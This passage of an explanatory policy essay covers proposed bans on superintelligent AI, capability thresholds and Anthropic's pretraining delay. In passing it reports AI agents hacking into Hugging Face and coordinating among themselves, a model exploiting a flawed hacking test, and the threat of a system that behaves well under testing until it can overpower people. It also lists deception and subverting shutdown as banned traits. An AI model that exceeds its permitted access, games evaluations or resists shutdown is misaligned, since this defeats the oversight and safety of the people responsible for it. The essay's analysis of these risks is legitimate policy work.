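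### What the bills define as dangerous

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, six weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. British legislators had a bill with the same aim (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) observed that even if the American bill failed, it showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policies.

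*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, comes close to the awakening story. It describes AI as "escaping human control" and quotes messages AI agents sent one another, such as "We should obey collective". It leaves out that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had made them less likely to refuse.

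*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Neither mentions experience or awareness. The first is broader than the usual meaning of the word, because it includes systems that only match human performance.

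The bill would also ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together describe five of them, and the sponsors' announcement also mentions subverting shutdown commands as a banned ability.

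| What the bill would ban | Closest technical term |
|---|---|
| Matching or exceeding people at a broad range of tasks | Capability |
| Being able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Capability |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Self-improvement |
| Modifying its own functions | Self-improvement |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Capability |
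| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Capability |
| Deceiving humans | Capability |
| Subverting shutdown commands | Capability, used to escape control |

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors had said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison and apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations. Reason also points out that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against self-improvement alone, which would make the missing definition a much more serious problem.

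Someone who expects a jump might favor the low threshold, since a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But some of the traits are much better warning signs than others. A model that can do most AI research is plausibly one step from a much stronger model. Programs have long been able to deceive humans, though, and courts would have to decide whether a poker program that bluffs counts as deceiving them.

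A few state legislators have introduced bills declaring that AI isn't conscious. Ohio's House Bill 469, which Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" under state law. It would bar them from becoming legal persons, marrying, owning property or managing a company, and would hold humans responsible for any harm they caused. A similar bill in Missouri is called the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act.

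These bills treat consciousness as a legal problem rather than a physical danger. Their sponsors don't want a company to escape blame by claiming that its machine acted on its own. That is sensible, but legislators could prevent it without taking a position on sentience. In 2024 Utah barred legal personhood for AI, plants and bodies of water in the same law, without having to decide whether any of them can feel. Declaring a machine non-sentient also doesn't make it so, and if legislators turned out to be wrong, the law would enforce a falsehood. The liability rules would be useful whether or not AI is sentient, because they would give the owner of the coffee robot a reason to protect its off switch.

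### Whether anyone will sound the alarm

If danger comes in a jump, governments have to act before they see it. Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for this in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017). He began with a 1960s experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students sitting alone, 75 per cent reported it. In groups of three, somebody reported it only 38 per cent of the time. If each student in a group had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the figure would have been about 98 per cent.

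The students could all see the smoke, but each saw the others sitting calmly and stayed put. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. He thought there would never be such a signal for AI, so he argued that people who say it is too early to worry should name the sign that would change their minds, though he suspected most couldn't.

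Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 that hardly any dangers except fire come with an alarm of this kind, yet people still act on many of them as evidence builds up. Her objection weakens the argument that people won't respond without an alarm. But the evidence doesn't help if it arrives too late, which is what Yudkowsky expects.

The summer of 2026 partly tested Yudkowsky's idea of an alarm. In September, Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. It had become respectable for the heads of competing companies to say this in public, which is much of what Yudkowsky wanted from an alarm. But an alarm also requires people to know how to respond, and political leaders and campaigners still disagreed about that. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While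 We Still Can*, urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot", while President Trump still described AI as a race that same week, saying "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported.

Trump's remark also shows that people who expect a single decisive breakthrough don't always favour caution. A government that expects one may want to ban it, but it may also want to achieve it first.

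If capability builds up gradually, governments can measure it, require companies to report incidents, and revise rules that turn out to be wrong. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* follows this approach by setting up a programme at the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. Mistakes in a testing programme are easier to correct than mistakes in a ban, provided the tests detect the danger. But a system that behaves well until it can overpower people would pass the tests. And if people gradually hand over their decisions to AI because they like the results, there may be no incident to report.

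### Turning a curve into a trigger

AI companies try to combine the two approaches with capability thresholds. A company measures a capability that grows gradually, such as skill at hacking, and chooses a level at which it must strengthen its safeguards or stop. It sets this threshold so that its staff can't keep putting off the decision, even though the capability doesn't change abruptly at that level.

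Suppose a company sets its threshold for safeguards at hacking tasks that would take an expert 50 hours, and needs three months to install them. If the length of task its models can handle doubles every eight months, the company has to start work when they reach about 39 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the faster rate that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the company has to start at about 32 hours. If one model manages 20 hours and the next manages 80, neither starting point helps, because capability jumps from below both of them to above the threshold.

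The other difficulty is that measurements are imprecise. ErnestScribbler calculated that METR's time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With the same margin of error, a measured 32 hours could be anything from 14 to 74, and the company might already have passed its threshold. Companies therefore sometimes act when they can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people making weapons of mass destruction.

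OpenAI reached the same position with hacking in August 2026, when it announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "Critical" ability, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether models had reached such thresholds, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI. A threshold works only if someone independent enough checks the measurement and the company then does what it promised. Sanders's office lists earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work on models they couldn't make safe, and complains that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back them up.

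### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's goals and the intended ones. No incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

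This less familiar kind of threshold concerned the company's precautions, which Amodei said fell short of the standard it wanted for its next model. He didn't say that a model had become too capable. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On that view, a widening gap between capabilities and prevention is reason enough to slow down, even without a dramatic event.

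Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models. He too rejects the idea that disaster is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Amodei faces the same problem of definition as Sanders and Casar. He complains that people often treat recursive self-improvement as all or nothing, although it covers "a broad spectrum of activities". At the mundane end, AI does jobs that Anthropic has given it for years, such as writing code that filters data. At the far end, an AI would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei wants a law that draws a line between these extremes, and suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before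 a company may use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period itself.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of each measure. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait for every new model throughout takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. The 14-day wait has more effect than the six-week delay because it interrupts the feedback loop with every new model. These are medians from very wide distributions, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting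 dates.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds, because officials can count chips in advance but would have to argue about capability after each test. He admits that disputed judgements about blocking models look unavoidable anyway, but would prefer governments to make them. Karpf also questions who should decide. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his September essay, and Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

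In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver near the Grand Canyon in fog too thick to see the edge. He thinks the driver has to stop rather than slow down. He had taken Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but after reading about the 14 days he revised the 50 to 85.

His comparison depends on how far the driver can see through the fog. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 needs only 31 per cent of the distance it needs at 90, while a car at 85 needs 89 per cent. A driver who can see some way ahead therefore gains a lot by slowing to 50 but little by slowing to 85. If the driver can see nothing, even slowing to 50 only delays the fall. Similarly, whether a slowdown makes AI safer depends largely on whether tests can detect danger before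 it is too late, and Amodei is much more hopeful about this than Häggström.

### Whether the story gets in the way

Some researchers, including Trippenbach and colleagues, suspect that the awakening story makes real warnings harder to take seriously. The killer-robots campaign is a partial counterexample, because governments began informal talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations about a year after its launch, despite its name. The talks became formal in 2017 but had not produced a treaty by the end of 2025. However, the states with the most advanced weapons had military reasons to resist one, whatever the campaign was called.

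A subtler complaint is that the story leads people to wait for the wrong sign, an unmistakable moment like Skynet's awakening after which nobody could doubt the danger. Scott Alexander argued in 2024 that people keep dismissing behaviour they would once have found frightening, because each case turns out to have a dull explanation. One of his examples was an OpenAI model that got round a broken hacking test by exploiting a mistake in the testers' setup. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents did something similar on a far larger scale, and the "Skynet Day" article reassured readers that Skynet "is not at hand". That was true, but Skynet is a poor standard for deciding whether a company's agents are under control. Nobody has measured how many people use it that way, so this objection rests on argument and a few examples.

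The argument for the story is that it makes an abstract risk easy to picture. Reagan asked his question after watching a film, though the expert warnings of the previous 16 years had not prompted him to. Selva could describe a difficult weapons problem in two words. In the test of several AI risk stories on readers in three countries, every story raised concern.

However, a vivid story doesn't need a machine that wakes up. In 2017 Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones find people by face recognition and kill them with small explosive charges. Millions of people watched it. The drones have no minds or wishes, and do exactly what somebody programmed them to do. The security analyst Paul Scharre accused the film of misleading the public, because it left out the defences that governments would develop against such drones.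 His criticism is about capability and countermeasures, and people can check it against evidence.
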